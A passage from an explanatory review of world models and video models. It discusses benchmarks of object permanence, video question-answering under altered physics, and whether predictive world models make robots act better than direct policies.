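| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that current systems bring an object back in the same condition as when it left, as if the event had stopped while out of sight. The averages support this only in part. The three models that returned the object most often scored about as well after its return as while it was visible, or better. The comparison is rough because the two columns cover different sets of videos. Still, these models seem to have trouble depicting the event even when it is visible, not just continuing it out of sight. Scores for Wan2.6 and Hailuo dropped after the object returned, which fits the conclusion better, but the drop is based on few videos.

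Models did worse when an object changed in place, as when someone folds or tips it, than when it moved to a new place. Gen3C scored 0.71 after an object had moved and 0.56 after it had changed in place. It works from a stored record of where surfaces were, which helps little with a change that happened off camera. In the Wan-Fun family, the larger model did no better. The version with 14 billion parameters scored 0.62 after the object came back into view, and the version with 1.3 billion scored 0.66.

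### When the video contradicts expectations

In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos rather than generate them. They simulated scenes with ordinary physics and scenes with altered laws, such as upward gravity or unusual friction. The benchmark has 15,229 questions about 3,382 videos. Some ask which law has changed, and others ask for a quantity, such as the height of one bounce relative to the last. A ball that leaves the floor at 80% of its impact speed should rise to 0.8², or 64%, of its previous height.

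Each model answered the same questions without the video, with its frames in order and with its frames shuffled. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% without the video, 55.9% with the frames in order and 43.8% with them shuffled, so it used both the content of the frames and their order. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, improved only from 36.5% to 43.2% with the video, though the researchers also limited it to much shorter answers.

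When shown scenes with altered physics, Qwen3.8-27B mostly replied that nothing was unusual. Expecting objects to fall is good common sense, but plausible reasoning also means giving up an expectation when the evidence contradicts it. Although a household robot won't need to cope with reversed gravity, it may encounter a floor that is more slippery than it looks. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was good at recognising that two videos shared the same change in physics, was poor at noticing when the change was of the same kind but a different strength.

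### Does better prediction make better robots?

A world model is useful to a robot only if it leads to better actions. Many robots use a direct policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction straight into movements. A robot with a world model would predict the results of several possible movements and then choose among them. This should help most when objects are hidden or a task has many steps.

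Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* and concluded that none can settle whether robots do better with a world model than with a direct policy. Of these, 113 measure whether a robot or other agent completes a task, but they generally accept any kind of system and do not compare the two approaches. Another 43 evaluate predictions or generated videos without acting on them. Only four turn a prediction into an action, and none of these compares the two approaches ability by ability.

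Jena and colleagues count 11 benchmarks that explicitly compare the two approaches, but that count seems too high because at least five of them involve no action. In one of these, ComPhy, a system must infer hidden properties such as mass from the way objects collide. So there is no good evidence yet on whether a higher score for video prediction makes a robot more capable. Jena and colleagues recommend running both kinds of system on the same tasks and reporting the difference for each ability.

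### How supporters of world models reply

Supporters of world models can point out that these tests cover only one kind. The Flip Test and the study of unseen events examined systems that generate video, which have to draw details such as leaves and shadows as well as predict what matters. Other designs predict less. For example, Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play games at a superhuman level without being given the rules, predicts only the quantities it needs for planning. Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of world models, proposes predicting an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 follows this approach. Zidan and colleagues say robots can use V-JEPA 2 for planning. They also cite the Dreamer systems, which learned complex behaviour by training on their own predictions.

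These successes came in games and control tasks, where a system has clear goals and gets constant feedback on its actions. They do not show that a model can learn everyday physics in general by watching, and they give some support to researchers who think a machine must act to learn.

Infants complicate that argument. Luo and colleagues note that babies only a few months old look longer at a precariously perched box when it does not fall, which suggests that they expected it to. Babies that young have had little practice handling boxes, so they may have learned this by watching, or they may be born with some expectations about objects. Their example therefore does not settle how a machine should learn.

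To improve video models, Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at a robotics centre in Beijing, recommend adding a memory for changes that happen out of view, and training that penalises a model when an event ends in the wrong state. The Flip Test, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes the model that came first in the test, proposes dividing the work: one system measures the scene, a simulator runs where necessary, and a video model draws the result. This would keep what machines have learned from text and images but return to an explicit description of objects, much as Davis and Marcus wanted. The approach has worked so far on scenes where one measurement decides the outcome, but many things in a kitchen are harder to measure.
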